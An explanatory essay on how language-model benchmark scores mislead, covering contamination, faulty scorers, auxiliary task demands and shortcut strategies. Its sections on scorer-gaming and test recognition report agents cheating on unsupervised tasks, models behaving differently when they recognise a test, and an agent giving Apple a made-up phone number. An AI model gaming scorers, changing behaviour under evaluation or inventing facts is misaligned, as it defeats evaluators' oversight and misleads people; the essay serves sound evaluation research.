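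Exposure in the later stage can have a much larger effect. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on about 14,000 examples, including three copies each of six benchmarks. The model averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% when it was fine-tuned on 15,000 clean examples instead and 61.2% with 1.2 million clean examples. Someone who saw only the rise from 42.5% to 53.3% couldn't tell whether the developer had added good training data or the benchmark questions.

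*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) finds direct evidence of contamination in public base models, which have been through only the first stage of training. Across 20 benchmarks, some models reproduced complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. Giving no credit for those items lowered some scores substantially and changed the ranking. This correction may be too harsh, because a model might have been able to work out an answer it had memorised.

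### Fresh questions and altered questions

Researchers without access to the training data can write new questions of the same kind and see whether the score drops. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They had people write new problems, each with a set number of solution steps, without help from language models. They discarded problems when a second person reached a different answer, then removed others to match the size of the answers in GSM8K. This left 1,205 of the 2,108 problems, which became GSM1k.

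Comparing scores on GSM8K and GSM1k only works if the two sets are equally hard. When annotators tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem among five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.36 GSM1k problems and 4.07 GSM8K problems. Two language models whose training data predates GSM8K did about equally well on both sets.

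The worst models scored about 8% lower on GSM1k, a set of new problems, than on GSM8K. Nearly all models in the Phi and Mistral families scored at least somewhat lower, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that assigned higher probability to the GSM8K test items tended to have larger drops, which is consistent with partial memorisation. Phi-2 dropped 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems, so its GSM8K score overstated a real ability.

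The leading models may have had cleaner training data, or they may have been good enough that contamination made no difference. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a gap, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

A gap on fresh questions doesn't prove memorisation, though. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that the new questions could be harder in some way nobody controlled for, or that models could have learned GSM8K's typical phrasing. It proposes training a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart by their surface features. If the classifier does no better than chance, the sets are probably well matched.

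Researchers can also alter the original questions. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and filled each with 50 combinations of names and numbers, keeping the reasoning the same. In another version they added a clause that sounds relevant but isn't. For example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The answer is 190, but several models subtracted the five small kiwis. Here are five of the 25 models they tested:

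| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 22.4% |
| Llama 3 8B (instruction-tuned) | 74.0% | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and are not capable of genuine logical reasoning. The middle columns give weak support for this. With only 100 original questions, a score of 87% has a standard error of about 3.4 points, and the score on the altered set adds further uncertainty to the comparison. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the original score as exact, which made most of the drops statistically significant. They conceded that the drops are not significant under a test that allows for uncertainty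 in both scores, but they didn't think such tests add much to their main point.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-ran the comparison on 20 of the open models with a statistical model that lets each template have its own difficulty. The change in accuracy was significant for only eight. They also found that the altered questions contained larger numbers than the originals, so some mistakes may have come from harder arithmetic. When they accounted for the size of the numbers, the change remained significant for four of the eight. The effect also disappeared for Phi-2 when it wrote a short program to do the arithmetic. A non-significant drop can still be real, and none of these models is recent, but the experiment is much weaker evidence against reasoning than the original conclusion suggests.

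Adding an irrelevant clause caused drops in scores far too large to be noise, but their meaning is less clear. Clauses in school maths problems are usually there for a reason, so a model might treat the irrelevant one as part of the problem. That would still be a failure for someone who wants the model to ignore irrelevant details, but it would be different from an inability to reason.

More recent evidence suggests that GSM8K's easy problems no longer reveal much contamination. *VeRA* (2026) generated fresh variants of several benchmarks and tested 16 models on them. The average score was 0.35 points higher on the GSM8K variants than on the original problems, and 15 of the 16 models did slightly better. Average scores fell on variants of harder problems from the AIME mathematics competition. The drops were 12.8 points for the 2024 competition and 6.9 for 2025 when Gemini 3 Pro wrote the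 variants, and 15.1 and 6.3 when Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them.

The variants may be somewhat harder than the originals, which would lower scores for both years. The extra drop for 2024 is better evidence of contamination than either drop alone, because those problems had been in circulation for a year longer. Scores on a less widely used benchmark, chosen as a control for difficulty, fell by only about one point. Familiarity with a problem seems to matter most when a model can't reliably solve it otherwise.

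### Faulty items and faulty scorers

If a scoring program rejects a share r of right answers and accepts a share a of wrong ones, a model whose true accuracy is p will score p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a. With r = 0.1 and a = 0.3, a model with a true accuracy of 60% scores 66%, and one with a true accuracy of 90% scores 84%. The program therefore overstates the weaker model's accuracy by 6 points, understates the stronger model's by 6 points, and reduces the gap between them from 30 points to 18.

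Scoring errors can be large. While measuring contamination, Schaeffer and colleagues found a bug in a widely used program for scoring MATH. It marked about 30% of the benchmark's own reference solutions wrong, so even a perfect model would have scored only about 70%. The developers have since corrected the program.

SWE-bench Verified has a similar problem with its items. It has 500 programming problems from real software projects and accepts a solution if the modified code passes a set of tests. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark, which the news site The Decoder covered in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions.

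The 59.4% amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%. The 59.4% rate shouldn't be applied to all 500, because OpenAI deliberately chose problems that models tended to fail, where such faults are most likely to turn up. The sample also provides little evidence about tests that are too lenient, since models would tend to pass those problems.

Tests that reject correct solutions lower the scores of models that solve the problems themselves, but they can also increase the advantage of having seen the solutions in training. If a test only accepts code that closely follows the original programmer's fix, a model that remembers the fix passes even though a model with a different correct solution fails. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in SWE-bench Verified during training, so a rise from, say, 80% to 90% could partly reflect better recall of solutions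 to badly tested problems. Epoch AI (2026), on its page *SWE-bench Verified*, now rates the benchmark as flawed.

### Satisfying the scorer without doing the task

An automatic scorer checks something easier to measure than the task itself, so a system can sometimes pass without doing what the evaluator wanted. In an extreme case, researchers built a "model" that gives the same output whatever the instruction. *Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) reports that it fooled automatic graders as advanced as GPT-4 about 80% of the time.

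Capable models can cheat on benchmarks without anyone designing them to. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, trace part of the problem to how developers train models. A task precise enough for a benchmark is also precise enough for reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model for outputs that score well. Such training can strengthen any behaviour that earns the reward, including what its designers would call cheating. Kapoor and colleagues find that cheating is common when agents work without supervision.

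How evaluators count cheating can greatly change a result. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates how long a task models can complete (their time horizons). In a June 2026 post, it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating.

There is no clearly right way to score an attempt in which the model cheated. If the model cheated because it couldn't do the task, evaluators should count the attempt as a failure. But it might have been able to do the task honestly and cheated because that was easier, in which case a failure mark underestimates its competence. Dropping the attempt could also distort the score, because a model may cheat more often on hard tasks, and the remaining tasks would then be unusually easy. METR doesn't consider these figures robust, and it had warned in May that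 its task suite gives unreliable estimates above 16 hours.

If a model exploits a loophole in the scorer, its attempt shows only that it can satisfy that scorer. An evaluator could find out whether it can do the task by closing the loophole and asking it to try again. How to score the cheating also depends on the purpose of the test. A company choosing a programming assistant has good reason to count it as a failure, even if the model could have solved the task properly.

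### Models that recognise a test

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. Researchers can measure this by asking a model whether conversations come from an evaluation or from ordinary use and checking its answers, or by counting how often its written reasoning mentions that it may be taking a test.

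Recognising a test affects a model's score only if the model then behaves differently. When it does, the test items are no longer a fair sample of the situations the evaluator cares about. As an invented example, suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests when it thinks it is being tested and 80% otherwise. If it recognises 90% of test items as tests and mistakes 5% of real requests for tests, it will refuse about 97% of harmful requests on the benchmark and about 81% in use. Adding more items of the same kind would make the benchmark estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 81%.

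Test recognition is a particular problem for safety benchmarks, since the evaluator wants to know what a model will do as well as what it can do. It can also hide an ability. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before a model's release, so a low score on a test of dangerous skills could give false reassurance. To find out whether recognition affects a particular score, researchers have to compare the model's behaviour on items that look like tests with its behaviour on similar items that don't, because counting how often it recognises tests doesn't show whether its behaviour changes.

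### Are benchmarks unfit to measure general competence?

Fodor, a researcher at the University of Melbourne, concludes that benchmark scores should not be relied on to indicate general cognitive capabilities. He argues that a high score is meaningful only if it is a good estimate of performance on related real-world tasks, and that it rarely is.

Part of his argument is that developers compete for the best scores, so they choose training data, model designs and settings that raise them. Psychologists see a milder version of this in people, whose IQ scores rise with coaching but become less predictive of performance elsewhere. A developer can tailor a language model to a test much more thoroughly than a teacher can coach a student.

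Like Schlangen, Fodor thinks that benchmark authors assume too much from the human case. FrontierMath is a set of new mathematics problems whose authors said that they "demand deep theoretical understanding, creative insight, and specialized expertise". Fodor replies that nobody had shown this for language models. The problems also have numerical answers, which are scored without checking the reasoning, so a model might reach the right answer through complicated but superficial rules of thumb.

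Finally, Fodor argues that models fail to learn the structure of problems. His evidence includes GSM-Symbolic and studies in which adding irrelevant details or reordering the premises sharply reduced accuracy. He saw no good reason to expect the new reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems step by step, to overcome this. In his view, they match and recombine reasoning steps from their training data but have no mechanism for learning the underlying structure.

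FrontierMath has since become a useful test of his argument. Its hardest part, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025, five months after his paper, and the best score at the time was about 5%. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* presented a corrected set of 43 problems, part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. That September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* on the Chinese technology site QbitAI. The model then solved the one problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

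The corrections make the two percentages hard to compare exactly, but they can't account for most of a rise from 5% to nearly 100%. Superficial guesses are also unlikely to give the right number on almost every problem. The result weakens Fodor's suggestion that a model could reach a high score on FrontierMath through superficial rules of thumb, without genuine mathematical competence. Leaked solutions remain a possible explanation. Fodor notes that OpenAI was one of the major funders of FrontierMath and had at least some of the solutions, though he was writing before Tier 4 existed. Problems that no mathematician has solved would be a better test in this respect, because they have no solutions to leak and experts would have to check the proofs.

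His claim that changing the numbers in a problem exposes a lack of reasoning has also become weaker. Długosz and colleagues undermine the original evidence, and the newer models in *VeRA* did as well on fresh GSM8K variants as on the originals. The AIME results do support his warning about overfitting. Benchmarks also saturate quickly, which could mean that models are learning the tests faster than the abilities, but real progress would produce the same pattern.

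The FrontierMath scores offer little evidence for or against his claim about relevance to real work. A model that can solve research-level problems with numerical answers may still be unable to choose a worthwhile question or do an accountant's job. Kapoor and colleagues propose studying this gap with open-world evaluations, in which researchers give an agent one long, messy task, usually in a real setting, and read the record of what it did. The researchers may step in when something unrelated to the ability under test blocks the agent.

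In their first such test, researchers asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent had to write the program, sign the app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and pass Apple's review. It succeeded with one avoidable intervention, after it forgot where it had stored some credentials. The test cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went on developing the app. Most of the rest went on having the agent repeatedly check whether Apple had finished its review.

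This counts against a strong version of Fodor's view, that models with good benchmark scores have little ability to do real tasks. But Kapoor and colleagues accept that one success shows what an agent can do under favourable conditions, and is little evidence of how often it would succeed. Such tests are also hard to repeat and can't rank models reliably. However, reading the record of what the agent did can reveal problems that a passing result would hide. For example, the agent gave Apple a made-up phone number during the App Store review.

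## When does a low score hide competence?

A model may fail a test item because it lacks the ability being tested, or because some other feature of the test prevents it from using that ability. Suppose a model can solve a share k of the items, and the testing conditions let it use its competence on a share d of those items. Ignoring lucky guesses, its score is k × d. A model with k = 0.9 and d = 0.6 scores 54%, and so does a model with k = 0.6 and d = 0.9. An evaluator can't tell from the scores which model is more competent.

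Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary factors" for the obstacles that lower d. In the published version of their paper, they define competence by what a system can do under "fair testing conditions" instead of ideal ones. Conditions are fair when no auxiliary factor impedes the mechanisms behind the competence. They describe three such factors: extra demands, limits on computation, and interference inside the model.

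### What can get in the way

An auxiliary task demand must lower performance and be conceptually independent of the ability being tested. Hu and Frank (2024) illustrate this with arithmetic in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. Larger numbers make the arithmetic itself harder, whereas turning the same sums into word problems adds an auxiliary demand, because the model also has to understand a story.

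A computational bottleneck limits how much work a model can do on the task itself, much as a student is limited when doing long multiplication without pen and paper. A standard Transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers for each token it produces, and Merrill and Sabharwal (2024) showed that it cannot solve many problems with sequential steps in a single pass. If the model first writes a chain of thought (intermediate text before the final answer), it can read its earlier steps and build on them. Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) found that a model did better on difficult mathematics and science questions when they let it write more of this text.

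A model that does better after writing out its reasoning may have needed the extra computation, or it may have needed the words. An experimental model built by Geiping and colleagues (2025) can help separate these explanations because it can repeat some of its internal computation without writing anything. Millière and Rathkopf gave it a sentence about someone who made small lamps from glow sticks and jars, but needed larger jars because something was too big, and the model had to fill in what was too big. After a few repetitions it favoured "jars", and after more it favoured "glow sticks", the correct answer. This is only one example, but the question and the weights stayed the same, so the extra computation must have made the difference.

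Mechanistic interference occurs when one process inside a model disrupts another that would have produced the right answer. For example, in small networks that have learned a general method for modular addition, memorised answers can interfere with that method. Millière and Rathkopf consider the objection that this explanation is too charitable to the model, whose competence is simply fragile. They reply that researchers can isolate the competent mechanism, so it exists even when something else suppresses its output. That reply is reasonable if the question is what the model has learned, but people who need the right output still can't rely on the model to produce it.

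### Asking a model about grammar

Grammar is a good test case because there are two quite different ways to measure what a model has learned about it. One is to compare the probabilities the model assigns to two sentences, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The opening words are the same in both sentences, so their probabilities cancel out in the comparison. If the model gives "has" a probability of 0.05 after "Every child" and "have" 0.001, and gives "studied" the same probability after either, the grammatical sentence is 50 times as probable and the model passes the item.

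The tester can also show the model both sentences, numbered, and ask which is better English. The model then has to understand the question, compare the sentences and give the number of the better one. A model that always answers "1" will score 50% when the tester presents each pair in both orders, even if it never makes an agreement mistake in its own writing.

In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) used this pair of sentences, among many others, to compare the two methods on six models, from an 80-million-parameter Flan-T5 to versions of GPT-3.5. Researchers had recently used such models' answers to prompts to draw sweeping conclusions about what the models don't understand. Measuring probabilities nearly always gave results equal to or better than prompting, and the two measurements agreed less as the prompt became less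 like ordinary word prediction. Models that did better than chance on grammar prompts did better when they saw both sentences together than when they judged one at a time. Hu and Levy concluded that failure on such prompts is not conclusive evidence that a model hasn't learned a rule.

Hu and Frank then asked whether extra demands hurt weak models more than strong ones, as they seem to hurt younger children more than older ones. They tested 13 open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. For grammar and word prediction, they compared the models' answers to prompts with the probabilities the models assigned. For two kinds of reasoning, they compared writing an answer with choosing one from given options. In three of the four areas, the gap between the harder method (prompts or written answers) and the easier one shrank significantly with model size. The exception was a set of trick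 problems. For example, if a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat, the coat costs $1.50, but $3 is the tempting answer. Larger models tended to prefer the tempting answer. In a separate test of one model at ten points in its training, the easier method also revealed an ability earlier.

The reasoning results are less convincing than they look because a model with no ability will sometimes pick the right option from a list but will hardly ever write the right answer unaided. Weak models could therefore show a large gap between the two methods without any hidden competence. The grammar comparison avoids this problem because guessing gives 50% by either method, but its interaction between method and model size was only just significant (p = 0.046).

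For larger models, however, prompting can be a better measure than probabilities. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested 17 recent open models on 282 pairs of sentences that differ in emphasis. For example, after the question "Who did Phil give a book to?", "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is natural and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. Every model gave the natural sentence the higher probability more often than chance, and the smaller models did better by this measure than when prompted. But several larger models did better when asked to choose between the two sentences. The highest accuracy, 95.3%, came from the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 with a prompt of this kind. Prompts that showed one sentence and asked for a yes or no generally worked less well.

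Pasternak's explanation is that models seldom add capitals or bold type unless asked. This makes both sentences improbable for reasons unrelated to their meaning, which adds noise to the comparison. Measuring probabilities therefore also imposes an auxiliary demand.

Measuring a model's probabilities and prompting it may not test the same knowledge. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, reasoned that if a model's answers about grammar draw on its own probabilities, they should match those probabilities better than they match the probabilities of another, nearly identical model. They tested 21 open models and did not find this pattern. Pasternak points out that this is a null result, and suggests that probabilities may reflect the knowledge a model uses to produce sentences, while answers to prompts reflect the knowledge it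 uses to interpret them. If so, a model could score low on one method and still have the other kind of competence.

### Nested clauses

In "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red", one clause sits inside another, and each verb has to agree with its own noun. Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, tested whether four versions of GPT-2 gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. The models were close to perfect on the inner verb when it came straight after its noun, as in "the man holds". When three words separated the noun and verb, as in the full example, the models fell below chance in one condition, where the inner noun was singular and the nouns on either side were plural. People in an earlier experiment also found such sentences hard but stayed above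 chance. Lakretz and colleagues concluded that Transformers are weak at recursive processing, which means applying an operation to its own output, such as putting clauses inside clauses.

Andrew Lampinen objected that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, whereas the models saw the test sentences with no introduction. He gave two versions of the Chinchilla model a few worked examples before each test sentence. Lappin (2026) summarises the results in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*. With two examples, the 7-billion-parameter version did at least as well as people, and the 70-billion-parameter version did better than people on almost all the structures. Both versions did better with eight examples. Millière adds that people may also need some practice before they do well on the hardest sentences.

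Lampinen's result undermines the claim that Transformers in general can't handle these sentences, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 could have, because Lampinen tested Chinchilla, a much larger model. It is also unclear whether Chinchilla used the examples to identify the task or to learn how to do it. The prompt with two examples contained less information than the instructions given to humans, which makes learning a less likely explanation, but the improvement with eight examples could involve some of both.

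People who misread a nested sentence can often work it out with time and effort, which is partly why linguists attribute the mistake to memory rather than grammar. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) argues that this does not apply to current language models, because there is no reason to think that more time or working memory would change how they handle such sentences. That argument is hard to defend for models that can reason in writing.

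Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, asked models questions about sentences with up to six nested clauses. Some described likely events, such as a truck hitting a car, and others unlikely ones, such as a horse trumpeting. Easy questions asked who did what, and hard ones asked about causes and consequences. Here are the scores of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the most deeply nested sentences:

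| Questions | Without extended thinking | With extended thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, likely events | 80.9% | 94.6% |
| Easy, unlikely events | 43.0% | 91.9% |
| Hard, likely events | 18.0% | 58.8% |
| Hard, unlikely events | 15.6% | 60.8% |

With time to reason, the model that scored 43% answered more than nine in ten of the same questions correctly, so it would be wrong to conclude from the 43% alone that it can't follow the grammar of these sentences without help from their meaning. But on sentences with one nested clause and unlikely events, its accuracy on questions of medium difficulty fell from 95.0% to 82.5% with more computation. The written reasoning includes cases where models found the right number of people or things in a sentence and then rejected it.

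Some of the remaining errors on hard questions, which Madhusudan and colleagues take as a sign of fundamental limits in processing structure, probably come from the questions themselves. On sentences with just one nested clause and likely events, Claude without extended thinking got 99.2% of the easy questions right but only 44.5% of the hard ones. It almost certainly parsed "The dog that the mailman startled barked", but the hard questions ask things like "What is the consequence of the dog's involvement?", to which the expected answer is "none".

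### Letter-string analogies

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) gave people and a version of GPT-3 several kinds of analogy problems, such as digit puzzles and letter strings. For example, if ABC changes to ABE, then MNO should change to MNQ, because the last letter moves forward two places. The model did as well as people or better in most settings, and they concluded that it had acquired a general ability to solve analogies without training on them.

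Critics suspected that the model relied on familiar material, since the alphabet appears in order all over the web. *Response* (2023) therefore gave people and GPT-3 a fictional alphabet that begins x, y, l, k, w, b, f, z, t, n, j. In this alphabet, changing "x y l" to "x y w" moves the last letter two places, so "f z t" should become "f z j". Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell (2024) also used scrambled alphabets and found that the models did worse. They took this as evidence that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy.

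In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that problems with a scrambled alphabet also require the model to count positions in an unfamiliar list, which language models of the time did badly without tools. GPT-4 did about as well as people on the altered problems when it could write and run code, and significantly worse when it couldn't. The program could count letters, but the model still had to work out which rule to apply.

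Lewis and Mitchell's side can cite the comprehension checks in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), where the models also had to name the letter just before or after a given one in the new alphabet. Passing this check would show that a model understood the new order, but the model could still lose count over two or more steps. Testing for that would also require asking for the letter two places on.

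The reply weakens the argument that lower scores on scrambled alphabets show a lack of analogical ability. It doesn't settle how general the ability is, because applying a familiar relation to unfamiliar material is arguably part of what makes reasoning by analogy general. People also have to keep track of positions, though they can look back at the printed alphabet. Millière and Rathkopf side with Webb and colleagues because, they argue, keeping track of positions is trivial for people and hard for the models. The results are also limited to GPT-3 and GPT-4, so they are weak evidence about models since trained to reason in writing.

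### The Illusion of Thinking

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) made the broader claim that such models have a basic limit on their ability to reason. Their evidence came from puzzles that could be made harder step by step. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models solved small versions of the puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy collapsed to zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had tokens to spare. Giving them the algorithm didn't prevent the collapse.

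One objection is that some answers were too long for the models to write out, since they had to list every move. With 15 disks, the list has 32,767 moves and would take about 328,000 tokens at 10 tokens per move. The limit was 64,000, so a model would fail however well it understood the puzzle. But the models were already failing at around 10 disks, where the list has 1,023 moves and would take only about 10,000 tokens.

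Small slips could explain some of those failures. A model that gets each move right with probability 0.999, independently of the others, completes all 1,023 moves correctly only about 36% of the time (0.999¹⁰²³). Whether such a slip counts as a failure of reasoning depends on whether the test is meant to measure knowledge of the method or the ability to carry it out without error.

In his comment *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Alex Lawsen reported that models did well on a 15-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle when he asked for a program that prints the moves. The models then didn't have to write out thousands of moves, but the task had also changed. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses, so the models may have recalled the program instead of working it out.

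Another objection is that some of the puzzles had no solution. In a river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people had to cross in a small boat, with rules about who could be left with whom. This is impossible for six or more pairs if the boat holds three, yet the Apple researchers counted the models' failures on those versions. These items are invalid, and a correct answer would have been that the puzzle can't be solved. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs and a boat that holds two, which can be solved in 11 moves, even though it could solve a five-disk Tower of Hanoi in 31 moves.

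*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2025) re-ran both puzzles. When the researchers used only solvable river crossings, the models handled versions with more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, the models still struggled at around eight disks, even when the researchers asked for the solution a few moves at a time. So the river-crossing collapse came largely from a fault in the test, but the models had a real difficulty with the Tower of Hanoi that output limits don't fully explain. All these results are for models from 2025, and difficulty carrying out long procedures is much narrower than an inability to reason.

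### Does the score belong to the model or the harness?

A model's score can depend as much on the harness as on the question. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small game-like environments that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out. People can solve all of the environments. As an invented example, suppose a model scores 60% with a standard harness used for every company's models and 95% with its own developer's harness. The developer's harness has extra features for managing the model's context, which is the text it can take into account at each step.

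A language model can't play a game without a harness, the software that describes the state of the game to it and carries out its moves. Both the 60% and the 95% are therefore scores for a model combined with a harness. The standard harness is the better basis for comparing models because the software stays the same, though it could still suit some models better than others.

The higher score adds evidence about why the model failed with the standard harness. If the developer's harness only manages the record of earlier moves, the model's weights were sufficient to work out the rules of nearly every game, and the model lost the 35 points mostly because it had poor access to that record. An evaluator who wants to measure the ability to infer rules could then treat memory as an auxiliary demand. But someone might reasonably think that deciding what to remember is part of learning in a new environment,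 in which case the developer's harness does some of the task. The two scores aren't enough to decide between these views, but researchers could learn more by adding the extra features to the standard harness one at a time and by trying similar features with other models.

### Testing an excuse

If a tester can always blame the prompt, the token limit or the harness, no failure can count as evidence that a model lacks an ability. Millière and Rathkopf's criterion partly prevents this. It counts a demand as auxiliary for a system, even if people find it trivial, when the failure comes from parts of the system that play no role in its normal successes. But the criterion can't be applied directly to most models because nobody knows which parts those are.

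Researchers can make progress without that knowledge by varying the suspected demand (d in the formula at the start) while keeping the tested competence (k) fixed. For letter strings, they could keep the scrambled alphabet and the same analogies but print each letter's position beside it. If counting was the obstacle, accuracy should rise nearly to the level for the ordinary alphabet. If accuracy hardly changes, counting doesn't explain the low score. They should also print the positions beside the ordinary alphabet, because an equal rise there would suggest that the numbers make the problems easier with any alphabet.

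It is hard to remove a task's extra demands without also supplying the competence being tested. A worked example of a nested sentence might show a model how to handle nesting, while an example of agreement in a short, simple sentence would explain the task without showing that. Letting a model write a program removes the need to count, but it might also let the model search through possible rules mechanically. Researchers can check for this by reading the program.

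Pasternak tested an explanation for low probability scores by drawing a prediction from it. If probabilities understated the larger models' grasp of emphasis because the models rarely produce capitals and bold type, then even stranger markers should lower the probability scores more than the forced-choice scores. He replaced the capitals and bold type with random strings of symbols, as in "Lucy only $:#swam#:$ yesterday", and kept the sentences the same. Accuracy fell overall, but less for forced choice, even after he allowed for the different starting points. The number of cases in which forced choice did significantly better than probabilities rose from five to twelve.

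If the result had gone the other way, Pasternak would have had to give up his explanation. An excuse that makes no testable prediction shouldn't raise anyone's estimate of a model's competence. When a model keeps failing after researchers have removed each obstacle its defenders named, missing competence becomes the more likely explanation, although the model's activations may still contain relevant knowledge that it doesn't express.

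## Can behaviour show which strategy produced the answers?

Suppose an evaluator has ruled out memorised answers, faulty scoring and unfair demands, and a model still gets 84% of the items right. The score is then a good measure of the model's performance, but more than one strategy could have produced it. A strategy here is a way of getting from the input to the answer, described at Marr's algorithmic level. Bayes' rule gives the effect of a test result on the odds between two candidate strategies, A and B:

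odds after = odds before × P(result | A) / P(result | B)

Suppose strategy A analyses the grammar of each sentence, strategy B only compares words, and both are expected to score 84%. A score of 84% then leaves the odds between them unchanged. Now suppose the evaluator finds an item that A gets right 90% of the time and B only 10% of the time. If the two strategies started out equally likely, a correct answer from the model makes the odds nine to one in favour of A, and a wrong answer makes them nine to one in favour of B. Correct answers to two independent items of this kind would make the odds 81 to one in favour of A.

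A few items on which the strategies give different answers can therefore be more informative than thousands on which they give the same answer. But to write such items, researchers first have to guess which strategies a model might be using.

### A shortcut for comparing sentences

Researchers use MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs (Williams et al., 2018), to train and test models on deciding whether one sentence implies another. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models trained on MNLI had learned to take a shortcut by answering "yes" whenever all the words of the second sentence also appear in the first. The shortcut gives the right answer for "The judge was paid by the actor", which implies "The actor paid the judge". But it also gives "yes" when the first sentence is "The actor was paid by the judge", which does not imply "The actor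 paid the judge".

Training on MNLI rewards a model for using this shortcut. The training set has 2,158 pairs that fit the shortcut and only 261 that contradict it, so the shortcut is right about 89% of the time when it applies. About half of the 261 have a negation in the first sentence only, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a model could handle those with another shortcut.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen then built HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs that tests for the word-overlap shortcut and two narrower versions of it. One of these is to treat any unbroken run of words from the first sentence as implied by it, which fails when "The senator near the lawyer danced" is paired with "The lawyer danced". The shortcuts give the right answer on half of the pairs, so a model that relies on them should score near 100% on that half and near 0% on the other. A model that analyses the grammar should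 do well on both.

The researchers tested four models, including BERT, an early Transformer. All four got nearly everything right where the shortcuts work, but they mostly scored below 10% where the shortcuts fail, although guessing would give 50%. Crowd workers got 75% of the "yes" pairs and 77% of the "no" pairs right, so the sentences were not simply confusing. Most of the networks were also capable of the task. After the researchers added 30,000 pairs of the same kinds to the training data, all the models did very well on HANS except one that had no access to word order.

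These results make it very unlikely that the models were consistently analysing grammar, but they don't show that the models always followed the shortcut. BERT scored 0% when the second sentence swapped subject and object, but 39% on pairs such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor". A model that only checked for shared words would have scored 0% on both types.

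### One hundred models with the same score

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on MNLI 100 times. They began with the same pre-trained network each time and varied only the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top. The resulting models were almost impossible to tell apart on new MNLI pairs, but not on HANS:

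| Test | Lowest of 100 models | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| New MNLI pairs | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| HANS, word overlap gives the right answer | 93% | 98% | 96% |
| HANS, word overlap gives the wrong answer | 5% | 55% | 28% |
| Subject and object swapped (part of the row above) | 0% | 66% | 19% |

Comparing the models' answers to individual MNLI questions would not have helped much either. On average, two models gave the same answer to 93.1% of the questions, and on two thirds of the questions all 100 models were right.

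An MNLI score of 84% didn't show whether one of these models would recognise that "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". Because the results varied so much between models, one trained copy isn't enough to draw conclusions about a type of network. But even the best model got only 55% on examples where word overlap is misleading, so none of them had mastered the grammar. They seem to have relied on word overlap to different degrees.

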